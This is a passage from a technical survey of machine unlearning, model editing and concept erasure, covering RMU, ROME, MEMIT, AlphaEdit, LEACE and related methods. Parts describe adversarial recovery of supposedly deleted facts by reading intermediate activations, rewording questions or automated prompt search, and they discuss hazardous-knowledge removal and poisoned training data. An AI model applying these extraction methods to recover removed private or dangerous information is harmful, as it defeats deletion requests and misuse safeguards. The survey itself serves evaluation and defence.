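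Their attack used an automated search for extra text that would make the model give the right answer. It succeeded in fewer than 50 steps on the original Yi-34B, a larger open-weight model, but still failed after 2,500 steps on the unlearned version. Li and colleagues took this as a sign that the knowledge could not be recovered. But the search works by estimating how each change to the prompt would affect the answer, and Dang and colleagues show that RMU makes these estimates close to zero. The attack may have failed because the search had too little information to guide it, even if the later layers still held the knowledge.

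RMU also removed too much. Accuracy on college biology held up, but accuracy on introductory virology and computer security fell sharply with CUT. The retain set was general Wikipedia text, which contains little that distinguishes hazardous virology from ordinary virology. Li and colleagues had collected retain sets for each subject, but found that CUT worked better without them, because training on harmless biology tended to restore the unwanted knowledge.

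### Untraining and unlearning

Researchers were thus using one word for two tasks. Triantafillou and colleagues call these tasks "untraining" and "unlearning", by analogy with training and learning. Training fits a model to particular examples, and learning happens when the model also does well on examples it has not seen. Untraining reverses the effect of particular examples, while unlearning has to generalise beyond them.

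They write S for the forget set and S^full for every training example that shows the unwanted behaviour or concept. With A for the training procedure and D for the full training data, the two tasks have different references:

- Untraining should give a model indistinguishable from A(D∖S), which trained on everything except the forget set.
- Unlearning should give a model indistinguishable from A(D∖S^full), which never trained on any example of the concept.

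For the invented novelist, S is the 3 withdrawn documents and S^full is all 40. Untraining the 3 lowers the rate at which the model names Trieste only from 96% to 95%. If models trained on none of the 40 documents name Trieste 2% of the time by chance, unlearning from the same 3 documents has to lower the rate from 96% to 2%.

For unlearning, the developer must also guess what the 3 documents represent. Two reviews and an interview could represent this novelist, writers from Trieste or literary journalism in general. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that S doesn't determine the concept when it is only part of S^full. If the developer can find all 40 documents, no guess is needed and the two tasks become the same.

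The distinction between untraining and unlearning affects which tests make sense and what counts as a failure. Membership inference on the 3 documents is a reasonable test of untraining, but an auditor testing for unlearning would do better to run it on the other 37. Triantafillou and colleagues cite a finding that models treated with gradient ascent or NPO stop producing the exact text in the forget set but still produce paraphrases of it. Whether this is a fault depends on which task NPO is supposed to perform, and they regard that as an open question.

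Their main evidence that the difference matters in practice is a 2024 study by Goel and colleagues on removing corrupted training data. The study compares a setting where the developer has found all the corrupted examples with one where the developer has found only some. Algorithms designed for deletion failed catastrophically in the second setting. This is expected, because even perfect deletion would leave a model that had trained on the corrupted examples nobody found. So a good deletion algorithm can be the wrong tool, but the study leaves open how much of S^full an unlearning algorithm needs, which Triantafillou and colleagues list among the questions that nobody has properly studied.

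Incomplete knowledge is only one obstacle. Yoon and colleagues cite experiments in which every example in the forget set was *poisoned*, meaning an attacker had planted it to cause some bad behaviour. Existing methods often failed to remove the behaviour.

### Which task should keep the name

Yoon and colleagues make nearly the same distinction, but they use "machine unlearning" only for what Triantafillou and colleagues call untraining, and they require a precisely specified forget set. They also require comparison with a retrained reference, though the distance from it can be measured in different ways, in weights or in behaviour. They sort the other uses of the term into five overlapping groups.

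| Yoon and colleagues' category | What it changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Output likelihood suppression | The probability of particular outputs | Gradient ascent, NPO |
| Internal representation obfuscation | Activations, so that the model becomes unreliable on the subject | RMU |
| Knowledge editing | What the model asserts about a fact or entity | Eldan and Russinovich's replacement text |
| Behavioural refusal | Whether the model answers | Training it to reply "I don't know" |
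| Inference-time intervention | The system around the model, with no change to its weights | Filters and added instructions |

By this scheme, none of the methods in this section is unlearning by design, and WMDP measures the suppression of a capability. Yoon and colleagues classify them this way because someone has to decide what such a target includes, which they regard as a policy decision. "Forget Stephen King" might cover his biography, his books, quotations from them or discussion of the film adaptations. A rule against helping with bombs might cover only step-by-step instructions or a good deal of chemistry.

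Triantafillou and colleagues argue that a concept does have a reference. Once somebody has said which examples belong to S^full, A(D∖S^full) is as well defined as any other retrained model, even if nobody can afford to train it. This holds for the novelist, whose 40 documents anyone could list, but the argument is weaker for broad abilities. They concede that a capability such as detecting edges in images may come from so many different examples that there is no natural set to remove, and they exclude such cases from their definition. That exception may also apply to some of the dangerous capabilities whose removal they count as unlearning. Helping to design a pathogen, for example, draws on virology, general chemistry, statistics and the ability to plan an experiment.

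The two papers also use different criteria, so they put the Harry Potter example in different categories. Triantafillou and colleagues classify by goal, and list removing the novels' copyrighted sentences from a model as an example of untraining. Yoon and colleagues classify by how the model is trained, and put Eldan and Russinovich's method under editing because it trains the model on substitute answers. The same experiment can therefore fit both categories.

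One compromise would be to keep "unlearning" for everything and add a qualifier, as in "data unlearning" and "concept unlearning". Yoon and colleagues could accept this if each label came with a stated guarantee and a matching test. Triantafillou and colleagues object that the labels don't make clear whether they describe the developer's input or the result. The developer always supplies data, but the result may be no change, the loss of one example's influence or the loss of a whole concept. They also argue that shared definitions would make it easier to compare results and choose suitable methods than if each paper defined its own problem.

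Yoon and colleagues also consider the more practical objection that a model which reliably doesn't answer is good enough. They agree that it often is when the only risk is that users will see certain information, but not when the data have changed the model's behavior more generally, as poisoned examples do. Others object that retraining a large model is too expensive to serve as a standard. Yoon and colleagues reply that the cost of checking a claim doesn't change its meaning, and that researchers who can't retrain should name the best available substitute or make a weaker claim.

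Their reply is persuasive against papers that claim to delete knowledge but only measure whether the model stops stating it. The choice of word matters less. If a developer can list every relevant document, the goals of both papers lead to the same model. The goals differ when the list is incomplete, as it nearly always is for dangerous knowledge.

### Rebuilding a capability from what remains

Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) argue in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that removing even a complete list of data does not guarantee that a model can't produce similar output, because models generalise from the remaining data. A developer could remove every copyrighted picture of Spider-Man it can identify and still leave photographs of people in Spider-Man costumes. Removing everything to do with spiders, comic books and the colours red and blue would be more thorough, but it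 would ruin the model for other purposes.

In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) apply the argument to dangerous abilities. They warn that after a developer has removed knowledge of a particular chemical synthesis, the model might reconstruct it from harmless chemistry or find a different route to an equally harmful substance.

The strength of this objection depends on the target, and it has little force against arbitrary facts. Nothing in general knowledge implies that an invented novelist came from Trieste, so a model without the 40 documents can only guess. Bogen and colleagues point out that a model might still generate a deleted phone number because it has learned what phone numbers look like, but it would be no more likely to generate the right number than any of the billions of other possible ones.

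Removing information may not be enough when a model can infer it from what remains. Bogen and colleagues describe a developer who removes one person's records but keeps those of many similar people. If a user supplies the person's age and address, the model may correctly infer something about their health. Similarly, a capable chemist can work out some missing steps of a chemical procedure from general principles. How many steps a model can fill in depends on how well it reasons, so a removal that is adequate for one model may not be adequate for a stronger one.

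The retrained reference has the same weakness. If a model that never trained on any document in S^full can work out the dangerous procedure, a perfectly unlearned model can too, and it will still meet Triantafillou and colleagues' definition. The objection therefore shows that unlearning may succeed at its own task without giving a developer worried about misuse what they need, which is a limit on what the model can do, whatever the source of the capability.

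Li and colleagues address part of the problem by trying to remove the precursors and components of the most dangerous knowledge. They also withheld 122 biology questions that were too sensitive to publish. Models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning, so the removal did extend to more dangerous facts. But multiple-choice questions only test whether a model can recognise an answer. To test Barez and colleagues' claim, researchers would have to give an unlearned model a task with many steps and all the harmless reference material it could use, then measure how far it got. Removing more precursors would make dangerous knowledge harder to rebuild, but it would also cause more losses like the one in introductory virology.

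A user can also supply the missing knowledge by pasting a research paper into the prompt, and no change to what the weights contain prevents that. Li and colleagues see unlearning as one safeguard among several. They suggest that a company could offer the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved virologists and security researchers, while firms that make synthetic DNA screen orders for dangerous sequences.

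## Model editing, which changes single facts

Model editing usually targets one fact that the model has wrong or that has changed since its training. Because the target is much smaller than a whole field such as virology, the editor does not have to guess where the field ends. The editor writes the fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (the novelist, born in, Trieste), and supplies a new object, such as Lisbon. This requires no forget set of documents, and the editor does not need to know where the model learned the old answer.

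Researchers judge an edit by three measures:

- **Efficacy.** The model gives the new answer to the question that the editor used. It continues "The novelist was born in the city of" with "Lisbon".
- **Generalization.** It gives the same answer to rewordings, such as "Which city does the novelist come from?"
- **Locality**, or specificity. Its other answers stay as they were. The hardest cases are close neighbours, such as other writers from Trieste, whom a clumsy edit would move to Lisbon as well.

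Meng and colleagues built a test set called CounterFact for their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). Each of its 21,919 records specifies a false statement to write into the model, which initially assigns it a low probability. On GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, ROME succeeded on 100% of the edited statements and 96.4% of the paraphrases. The model still preferred the right answer for 75.4% of the neighbours (prompts about related subjects, whose answers should not change), down from 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning on the new statement also succeeded on 100% of the edited statements, but the model then preferred the right answer for only 40.4% of the neighbours.

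In CounterFact, an edit counts as effective if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one. The old answer doesn't have to become improbable, so a model that gave the new answer 11% and the old one 10% would pass. ROME did much better than this minimum. The new answer led by an average of 97.9 percentage points on the edited statements and 62.7 on paraphrases.

The model also makes up whatever details the editor didn't supply. After an edit that made medicine Pierre Curie's field, GPT-2 XL wrote that he worked with the physician Joseph Lister and invented the first vaccine. Edits work in only one direction. Meng and colleagues found that a model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle". A model edited to place the novelist in Lisbon might therefore still name her when a user asks for writers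 from Trieste.

### ROME: a layer as a key-value memory

Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token's vector separately. Meng and colleagues used the noise experiments described earlier to single out the feed-forward parts of the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. Restoring these raised the average probability of the right answer by up to 6.6 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for attention at the same token.

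The feed-forward part uses two matrices in turn. The first, followed by a simple nonlinear step, produces a vector k that identifies the subject. The second, W, turns k into v = Wk, which the layer adds to the token's vector. Meng and colleagues treat W as a memory in which k is the key that the model looks up and v is the value it finds there. ROME then makes an edit in three steps:

1. Find the novelist's key, k\*, by averaging the keys that the model computes for her name after 50 short random pieces of text.
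2. Find a new value, v\*. A search adjusts the layer's output at her name until the model answers "Lisbon", while keeping its continuation of "The novelist is a" nearly unchanged.
3. Change W so that it returns v\* for k\* and disturbs its other pairs as little as possible.

The third step has an exact solution. Let K and V be matrices whose columns are the old keys and values, and assume that training found the W with the smallest total squared error, ‖WK − V‖². Setting the derivative to zero gives

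W C = V Kᵀ, where C = K Kᵀ

The new matrix Ŵ should minimise the same error, but with the condition that Ŵk\* = v\*. The standard method for a minimum under a condition introduces a vector of unknown multipliers, Λ:

Ŵ C = V Kᵀ + Λ k\*ᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves (Ŵ − W) C = Λ k\*ᵀ, and therefore

Ŵ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

Putting this into Ŵk\* = v\* gives the multipliers:

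Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) ÷ ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The numerator is the gap between the new value and the current one. The factor C⁻¹ makes the change smaller along directions that common keys use. Nobody has a list of the keys from training, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from a sample of Wikipedia. The change is a column multiplied by a row, which is a rank-one matrix.

For a two-dimensional example, let the two numbers in each value be scores for Trieste and Lisbon.

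- W has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0).
- The novelist's key is k\* = (1, 1), so Wk\* = (1, 0), which means Trieste.
- Another writer from Trieste has the key (1, 0), which also gives (1, 0).
- In the text sample, the key (1, 0) occurs four times and (0, 1) once. C therefore has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.
- The new value is v\* = (0, 1), which means Lisbon.

The gap is (−1, 1). C⁻¹k\* is (0.25, 1), and its dot product with k\* is 1.25. Dividing the gap by 1.25 gives Λ = (−0.8, 0.8). The change therefore has rows (−0.2, −0.8) and (0.2, 0.8), and Ŵ has rows (0.8, −0.8) and (0.2, 0.8). The output for the novelist is now (0, 1), as the editor wanted. The output for the other writer is (0.8, 0.2), which still favors Trieste, but less strongly than before.

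Without C⁻¹, the other writer would have ended up at (0.5, 0.5), a tie between the two cities. In exchange for this protection, the output for the rare key (0, 1) changes from (0, 0) to (−0.8, 0.8), so the edit does the most damage to the subject that the sample mentions least.

### Thousands of edits: MEMIT, AlphaEdit and WISE

Small losses from individual edits add up. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that repeated edits to GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, steadily damaged neighbouring facts. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues used ROME to make 10,000 edits to GPT-J in a row, with questions from the zsRE dataset. The model then answered only 21.0% of the edited questions correctly, down from 26.4% before any editing. Its accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 27.0% to 0.9%.

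Their own method, **MEMIT**, makes all the edits at once. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains, ROME requires the new value exactly, whereas MEMIT counts any shortfall as one more squared error to minimise. The change to W is

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Here K₁ holds the new keys, R holds the gaps between the new values and the current ones, and C₀ is C multiplied by a number that sets how much the old pairs count. With C₀ = C, the novelist in the example would get (0.44, 0.56) and the other writer (0.89, 0.11). The edit disturbs the other writer's result less, but Lisbon is only narrowly ahead for the novelist.

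MEMIT makes up for this by spreading the edit over several layers, which in GPT-J are layers 3 to 8. The change to the first layer is meant to close a sixth of the gap, the next a fifth of what remains, and so on until the last, which is meant to close the rest. After 10,000 edits, the model answered 96.7% of the edited questions and 89.7% of the paraphrases correctly, and its accuracy on unrelated facts was almost unchanged at 26.6%.

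*AlphaEdit* (2024) protects the old pairs more strictly by restricting each change to the *null space* of the old keys. A change in that space has no effect on what the layer returns for those keys. In the example, the change would need the rows (0, −1) and (0, 1) to protect the other writer's key completely. The novelist would get (0, 1) and the other writer would stay at (1, 0). If the editor also had to protect the key (0, 1), no change would be possible, because the two protected keys would use up both dimensions. Keys in real models have thousands of dimensions, which leaves more room for changes.

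**WISE** leaves the original weights unchanged. Hossain and Kagal (2025), in *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, describe it as putting all edits into a separate side memory, which the model uses when a question requires one of them. This is a sensible way to protect the model's other knowledge, but the old fact stays in the main memory, where someone with the weights could reach it by bypassing the side memory.

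### Locating a fact and changing it

ROME and MEMIT edit layers chosen through experiments on where a model stores its facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that locating facts this way doesn't help in choosing which layers to edit. They used the same noise-and-restore method to locate 652 facts that GPT-J reproduced correctly. They then used ROME to edit each fact at several layers, from the first to the last, and measured how much each edit raised the new answer's probability.

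The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success. Adding information about where each fact was located raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for GPT-J, edits were slightly less successful when more of the fact appeared to be stored there.

The 94.7% is less impressive than it looks, because average success was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, which probably accounts for much of the variation. Still, the same pattern held for other measures of success, other editing methods and a second dataset, and when the aim was to erase a fact rather than replace it. The researchers caution that they studied only short English statements and models no larger than GPT-J. They don't dismiss the earlier experiments, which correctly identified the last token of the subject's name as a good place to edit.

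Their explanation is that many layers could hold a fact, and an edit at one layer can override what others contribute. This helps someone correcting an error, since the edit works at almost any layer. But a successful edit doesn't show that the original information has gone, which is a problem for someone trying to remove a fact.

### Traces that a cooperative user would not look for

Model editing researchers usually assume that users want the new answer and won't try to recover the old one. This is reasonable for corrections, because a model that has learned the name of a company's new chief executive should still know who the previous one was. But because of this assumption, researchers rarely test what remains of the old fact, and none of the three standard measures covers it.

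When researchers do worry about traces of the old answer, it may be because the traces make the edit less reliable. *CoME* (Jung, Seo and colleagues, 2025) argues that old and new answers coexist in an edited model and interfere with each other. Its method estimates the change that would strengthen the old answer and subtracts it, except for the part shared with the new answer's change. Over 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, this raised MEMIT's success on paraphrases from 88.6% to 91.1%, while locality fell from 73.7% to 73.2%. The improvement is small, and producing the new answer more often is weak evidence that the old one can't be extracted.

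*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that ROME's rank-one change can reveal which layer the editor altered and what kind of fact the edit concerned.

Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, tested edits against an adversary who wants the old answer. In their main experiment, they took 587 CounterFact questions that GPT-J could answer and used ROME to replace each answer with the meaningless word "dummy", editing one fact at a time. The edits worked by the usual measures, with accuracy on random other facts falling by less than one percentage point.

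Patil and colleagues gave the adversary 20 guesses for each fact. They allowed several because a thief could try each guess as a password, and a harasser could write to every address on a short list. Someone who had asked for their address to be deleted would also object if the model still produced it as one of 20 candidates.

An adversary with access to the weights recovered the answer 38% of the time by reading the activations in the middle layers as if they were the model's final output. The old answer often appears there and then disappears before the last layer. An adversary who could only send prompts succeeded 29% of the time by repeatedly rewording the question. MEMIT did worse than ROME in most of the tests, and in one the adversary recovered 89% of the supposedly deleted facts. Patil and colleagues note that MEMIT's edits were also gentler, which may explain part of the difference.

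Ordinary editing trains the model to give a specific wrong answer instead of "dummy". After ROME edits of this kind on CounterFact, an adversary with the weights still had the true answer among its 20 candidates over 99% of the time. On zsRE the figure was 45%, so the result depends heavily on the facts involved.

Some of these successes may be luck. CounterFact has an average of about 60 possible answers for each type of question, so 20 random guesses from a list of those answers would include the right one about a third of the time. The attacks did not use such a list, but comparing their results with those from a model that never knew the facts would show how much chance contributes. Luck is a less likely explanation for the single-guess results, because the adversary succeeded 18% of the time, while a random choice among 60 answers would be right less than 2% of the time.

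Patil and colleagues also tried several defences, but none worked against every attack. The best one trained the middle layers to spread their predictions over as many words as possible, and cut the success rate of attacks on ROME's activations from 38% to 2.4%. Attacks that reworded the question still worked 28% of the time. Adding reworded questions to the edit helped only when the edit was strong enough to damage other knowledge.

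### Removing a fact by editing the answer to a refusal

If an editor can change "Trieste" to "Lisbon", they can also change it to "I don't know". Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Editing as Unlearning*, treat unlearning as this special case of editing and ask whether editing methods can compete with unlearning methods. They tested five of the former and four of the latter on two kinds of fact:

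- **Pretrained facts**, which the models had learned in pretraining. These came from 217 questions about the real world, 40 of which formed the forget set.
- **Fine-tuned facts**, which the researchers taught the models shortly before trying to remove them. These came from 400 questions about invented contracts, with 20 in the forget set.

The main score is the share of words in the correct answer that also appear in the model's answer. After unlearning, it should be low on the forget set and high on the retain set. Before unlearning, Llama 2 scored 0.82 on the pretrained facts and Mistral, another open-weight model, scored 0.86. Both scored 1.0 on the fine-tuned facts. The table gives the forget score, then the retain score. Gradient difference is gradient ascent with added training on the retain set, and DPO trains the model to prefer "I don't know" to the original answer.

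| Method | Llama 2, pretrained | Mistral, pretrained | Llama 2, fine-tuned | Mistral, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.30 / 0.62 | 0.00 / 0.52 | 0.25 / 0.80 | 0.22 / 0.76 |
| DPO | 0.36 / 0.45 | 0.03 / 0.43 | 0.18 / 0.86 | 0.00 / 0.06 |
| WISE | 0.28 / 0.76 | 0.05 / 0.13 | 0.68 / 0.94 | 0.05 / 0.36 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 / 0.69 | 0.26 / 0.66 | 0.05 / 0.25 | 0.05 / 0.12 |

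AlphaEdit beat gradient difference on both counts on Llama 2's pretrained facts, without training on a retain set. It was also the least affected when the researchers reworded the questions. Its forget score rose only from 0.08 to 0.14, while the score for gradient difference rose from 0.30 to 0.42.

On the fine-tuned facts, AlphaEdit still removed the targeted knowledge well, but it also removed most of what the model should have kept. Its retain score was 0.25, compared with 0.80 for gradient difference. Li, Wang and colleagues suggest that models may store knowledge from pretraining and fine-tuning differently, and that editing suits knowledge from pretraining.

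Their Mistral results weaken that conclusion. They combine the two scores by subtracting the forget score from 1 and adding the retain score. On Mistral's pretrained facts, the unlearning method gradient difference scores 1.52 and the editing method AlphaEdit scores 1.40. The evidence that editing works better on pretrained facts therefore comes mainly from the other model in the table.

ROME and MEMIT at first damaged Llama 2 so badly that it scored near zero on both sets. Li, Wang and colleagues fixed this by joining several questions into one and giving them a single refusal. With 80 facts to forget and five questions in each group, ROME and MEMIT had combined scores of 1.622 and 1.632, slightly above the 1.596 for gradient difference. Normal editing couldn't use this method because each fact needs its own new answer.

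A low forget score doesn't guarantee a sensible reply. When the researchers asked who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, one edited model answered "204 years ago". They therefore had the model write a suitable refusal to each question before the edit. Twenty people rated the results for trustworthiness from 1 to 5. AlphaEdit's average rose to 2.01, while WISE's fell to 2.93 but remained the highest.

These tests measure what the edited models output, and the rewording test covers part of what a determined user might try. The main experiments don't include attempts to recover the facts by further training, or to read them from the activations as Patil and colleagues did. Both leading editing methods may well be vulnerable to such attempts, because AlphaEdit builds on MEMIT, which leaked more than ROME in most of Patil and colleagues' tests, and WISE keeps the original weights. The results are evidence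 that the edits suppress the facts well, but without recovery tests they don't show whether the facts have been removed.

Hossain and Kagal compared edited models with a retrained reference model, a test closer to what data deletion requires. They applied ROME, WISE and IKE to TOFU's invented authors, with a tenth of the authors in the forget set. IKE changes no weights but puts examples of the desired answers in the prompt. They tried each method with three kinds of new answer: the word "dummy", a wrong answer, or an evasive reply that acknowledged the topic.

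Only two of the nine combinations reached the usual threshold of 0.05 for forget quality, and none of the four unlearning methods did. ROME with "dummy" scored 0.121, but the model's utility was 0.153, compared with 0.614 for the retrained reference. IKE with wrong answers scored 0.249, with a utility of 0.473.

IKE came closest to the retrained model on forget quality, even though its weights still contain everything they did before. A developer who relied on that measure alone could mistake a carefully written prompt for deletion.

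WISE preserved the model's utility but failed at unlearning, partly because the version Hossain and Kagal used didn't apply its edits when the model generated text. Their poor results therefore don't directly contradict the better ones from Li, Wang and colleagues.

### Whether unlearning is a branch of editing

Researchers disagree about how unlearning and model editing are related. *OFFSIDE* (2025), a benchmark for removing false transfer rumours about footballers, calls them "two distinct research areas" with their own data formats and evaluation standards. Zeng, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Benign Memory Forgetting for Selective Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning*, describe unlearning as a specialised branch of editing. But they consider editing methods unsuitable for unlearning, because most were designed for a few isolated facts and cause severe forgetting when applied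 to many. This was true of ROME, but the objection is weaker for later methods, since MEMIT can make 10,000 edits.

Patil and colleagues give a better reason to bring the fields together. When a model reveals someone's address in response to a harmless question, the problem is the answer, and that person may not care which documents it came from. Editing acts on the answer directly. Li, Wang and colleagues add that a chat model usually says it doesn't know when asked about something it has never seen, so a refusal reasonably imitates a model that never learned the fact.

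That imitation is often inaccurate. The retrained reference model for the novelist would still output "Trieste", and even a reference model trained without any source for the fact may guess instead of refusing. An observer can also infer from a refusal to answer one particular question that somebody asked for the answer to be removed.

Editing also requires a list of questions. An editor can list every important question about one person's address, along with many rewordings, but not every dangerous question about virology, because some haven't occurred to anyone yet. Treating unlearning as editing therefore makes most sense when the target is a small set of known facts and the only concern is the model's output to users.

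## Concept erasure in representations and in image generators

*Concept erasure* is the task of removing a diffuse concept, such as gender or a painter's style, from a model. Such a concept may affect almost any output, so nobody can list all the questions that matter, as an editor can for one person's birthplace. Two groups of researchers work on the problem separately. Language researchers concerned about bias erase concepts from activations. They can prove which classifiers will then fail to detect the concept, but these proofs are of little help in predicting how the model will behave. Computer vision researchers erase concepts from image generators and measure what the generator produces afterwards, without proving anything about what it could still produce.

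### Projecting out one direction after another

A company that screens job applications might use a language model to turn each one into a vector of activations, then train a small classifier on the vectors. If the vectors contain the applicant's gender, the classifier may use it. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, proposed *iterative nullspace projection*, or INLP, to prevent this:

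1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors. The weights it gives to a vector's numbers define a direction.
2. Set every vector's component along that direction to zero, which makes the classifier useless.
3. Train another classifier on the new vectors, remove its direction too, and repeat until no new classifier does better than always guessing the most common label.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on GloVe, an older system that gives each word one fixed vector. Before erasure, a linear classifier perfectly separated words with male associations from words with female ones. After 35 rounds, its accuracy was 49.3%, but a small neural network still achieved 85.0%. They had expected this, because INLP is only designed to defeat linear classifiers.

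Each round of INLP also deletes any other information the vectors held along the direction it removes. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single well-chosen projection removed gender information about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and changed the other relationships between words less.

### Linear guardedness and the LEACE projection

*LEACE* explains why one projection can be enough. Let X be the vector and Z the concept's label. X *linearly guards* Z if, for every convex loss, no linear predictor of Z from X has a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor, which gives the same answer for every vector. A loss is *convex* if the loss for the average of two predictions is never more than the average of their losses. Squared error and the usual losses for training linear classifiers are convex.

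Linear guardedness is equivalent to either of these conditions:

- The average of X is the same for every value of Z.
- Cov(X, Z) = 0, which means that no number in the vector has any covariance with the label.

The proof that equal averages are sufficient is short. With a convex loss, replacing all the predictions for a group with their average can't increase the expected loss. For a linear predictor, that average is its prediction for the group's average vector. If all the groups have the same average vector, the averaged prediction is the same for every group, so a constant predictor does at least as well as the original.

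Many projections make the covariance zero. The LEACE projection is the one that changes the vectors least, in mean squared distance:

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

- **μ** is the average vector.
- **W** rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction, and **W⁺** reverses the rescaling.
- **P** is the orthogonal projection onto the directions in which the rescaled vectors have covariance with the label.

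For a yes-or-no concept, let s = Cov(X, Z), and let Σ be the covariance matrix of X. If Σ has an inverse, the formula simplifies to

r(x) = x − s × (sᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)) ÷ (sᵀΣ⁻¹s)

This is the same calculation as a ROME edit of the identity matrix, with s as the key and zero as the new value.

For example, take a collection of English and Italian texts in which half the texts in each language are about the invented novelist. Let *a* be +1 for English and −1 for Italian, and let *b* be +1 for texts about her and −1 for the rest. Suppose the model represents each text as (a + b, a), so the four kinds of text have vectors (2, 1), (0, 1), (0, −1) and (−2, −1). Only the first number covaries with the topic. Setting it to zero would hide the topic, with a mean squared change of 2. LEACE instead turns each vector into (a, a). This keeps the part of the first number that depends on language, so the mean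 squared change is only 1.

*LEACE* also tested the method on real activations by removing gender from the vectors that BERT, an early language model from Google, computes for short biographies. A classifier's accuracy at predicting each person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between men and women in how often it recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But retraining the profession classifier on the erased vectors raised the gap to 0.158. A linear classifier still could not recover gender from these vectors, so this guarantee alone does not make a classifier fair.

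### A concept that survives a valid guarantee

Suppose the vectors are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), all equally common, and the label is the sign of x₁·x₂, so it is +1 for the first and last vectors and −1 for the other two. Both groups have the average (0, 0), so the covariance between the vectors and the label is already zero and LEACE changes nothing. But multiplying the two coordinates still gives the right label every time.

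Even a linear classifier can beat chance in accuracy here. Suppose it scores each vector with x₁ + x₂ − 1 and predicts +1 when the score is positive and −1 otherwise. The scores are 1, −1, −1 and −3, so three of the four predictions are right. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about expected loss. The squared errors of the scores are 0, 0, 0 and 16, which average 4, whereas always predicting 0 gives an average of 1.

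Ravfogel and colleagues had defined linear guarding by accuracy. These four vectors fail that definition but meet the one in *LEACE*, so finding a linear classifier with 75% accuracy doesn't show that LEACE malfunctioned. That accuracy is still a problem for someone who wanted to hide the label.

### Hidden overall, readable within a group

Linear guardedness across a whole dataset doesn't guarantee it within each subgroup. Ravfogel and colleagues warned that a linear classifier might fail to predict gender across all the biographies but still predict it among the nurses. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved that a developer sometimes has to choose between protection across the dataset and protection within subgroups.

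In the main example, a hospital publishes vectors computed from chest X-rays so that others can train a detector for collapsed lungs. The hospital wants to hide which patients have a chest tube. The attacker knows whether some of the patients have one, trains a classifier on those patients' vectors and applies it to the rest.

Suppose that 80% of patients with a tube have a collapsed lung, compared with 10% of patients without a tube. To hide the tube among patients with the same diagnosis, the hospital makes the average vector for each diagnosis the same with and without a tube. The overall averages for patients with and without a tube then differ by 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 times the difference between the two diagnoses' average vectors. The hospital can remove this overall difference only by giving both diagnoses the same average vector, but then a linear detector could not tell the diagnoses apart.

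In He and colleagues' tests on real X-rays, tube status remained detectable within each diagnosis after LEACE. Their variant removes the differences within each diagnosis, but tube status can still be partly predicted from the diagnosis itself. With this variant, a linear detector regained most of the accuracy it had lost with LEACE, and tube status was little or no more detectable within each diagnosis than after LEACE.

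### Erasure against nonlinear classifiers

Attackers can also use nonlinear classifiers, so Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, use a broader measure of dependence, the Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC). It measures covariance between smooth functions of the vector and of the label, as well as between the raw numbers. In the example with four vectors, x₁·x₂ is such a function, and its covariance with the label is 1. For a rich enough set of functions, an HSIC of zero means that the vector and the label are independent, so no classifier, linear or nonlinear, can do better than chance.

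Obliviator trains a series of small networks to lower the HSIC, a measure of statistical dependence, between the vectors and the concept and to preserve other information. On three text datasets, nonlinear classifiers could still recover gender or race with accuracy 8 to 14 percentage points above chance after the best earlier methods were applied. After Obliviator, their accuracy was close to chance on all three.

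*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) reports that after Obliviator had reduced gender accuracy on BERT vectors to near chance, the vectors could be used to predict profession with only about 56% accuracy, or 61% if Obliviator could use profession labels. The paper's own method kept about 74% without such labels. Much of the loss in profession accuracy therefore came from the way Obliviator erased gender, rather than from removing gender itself.

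Simai and colleagues train an encoder to turn each vector into an erased one, and a decoder to reconstruct the original from the erased vector and the gender label. Training reduces both the reconstruction error and the HSIC, a measure of statistical dependence, between the erased vector and gender. Because the decoder receives the label separately, it doesn't have to get gender from the erased vector.

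Perfect reconstruction and complete independence together would provably remove the concept and preserve everything else, but training achieves neither exactly. The proof also assumes that the concept is independent of all other information, which is false for gender and profession. The evidence that the method works on real data is therefore that the classifiers tested failed to recover the concept, and a better classifier might succeed.

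*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) bounds how much information a vector can keep after all information about a concept is removed. The maximum is H(X | Z), the uncertainty about the original vector X when the concept Z is known. For example, if X is equally likely to be any of four vectors, it carries 2 bits of information. If two of those vectors belong to each value of a yes-or-no concept, the concept accounts for 1 bit, and the erased vector can keep at most the remaining 1 bit.

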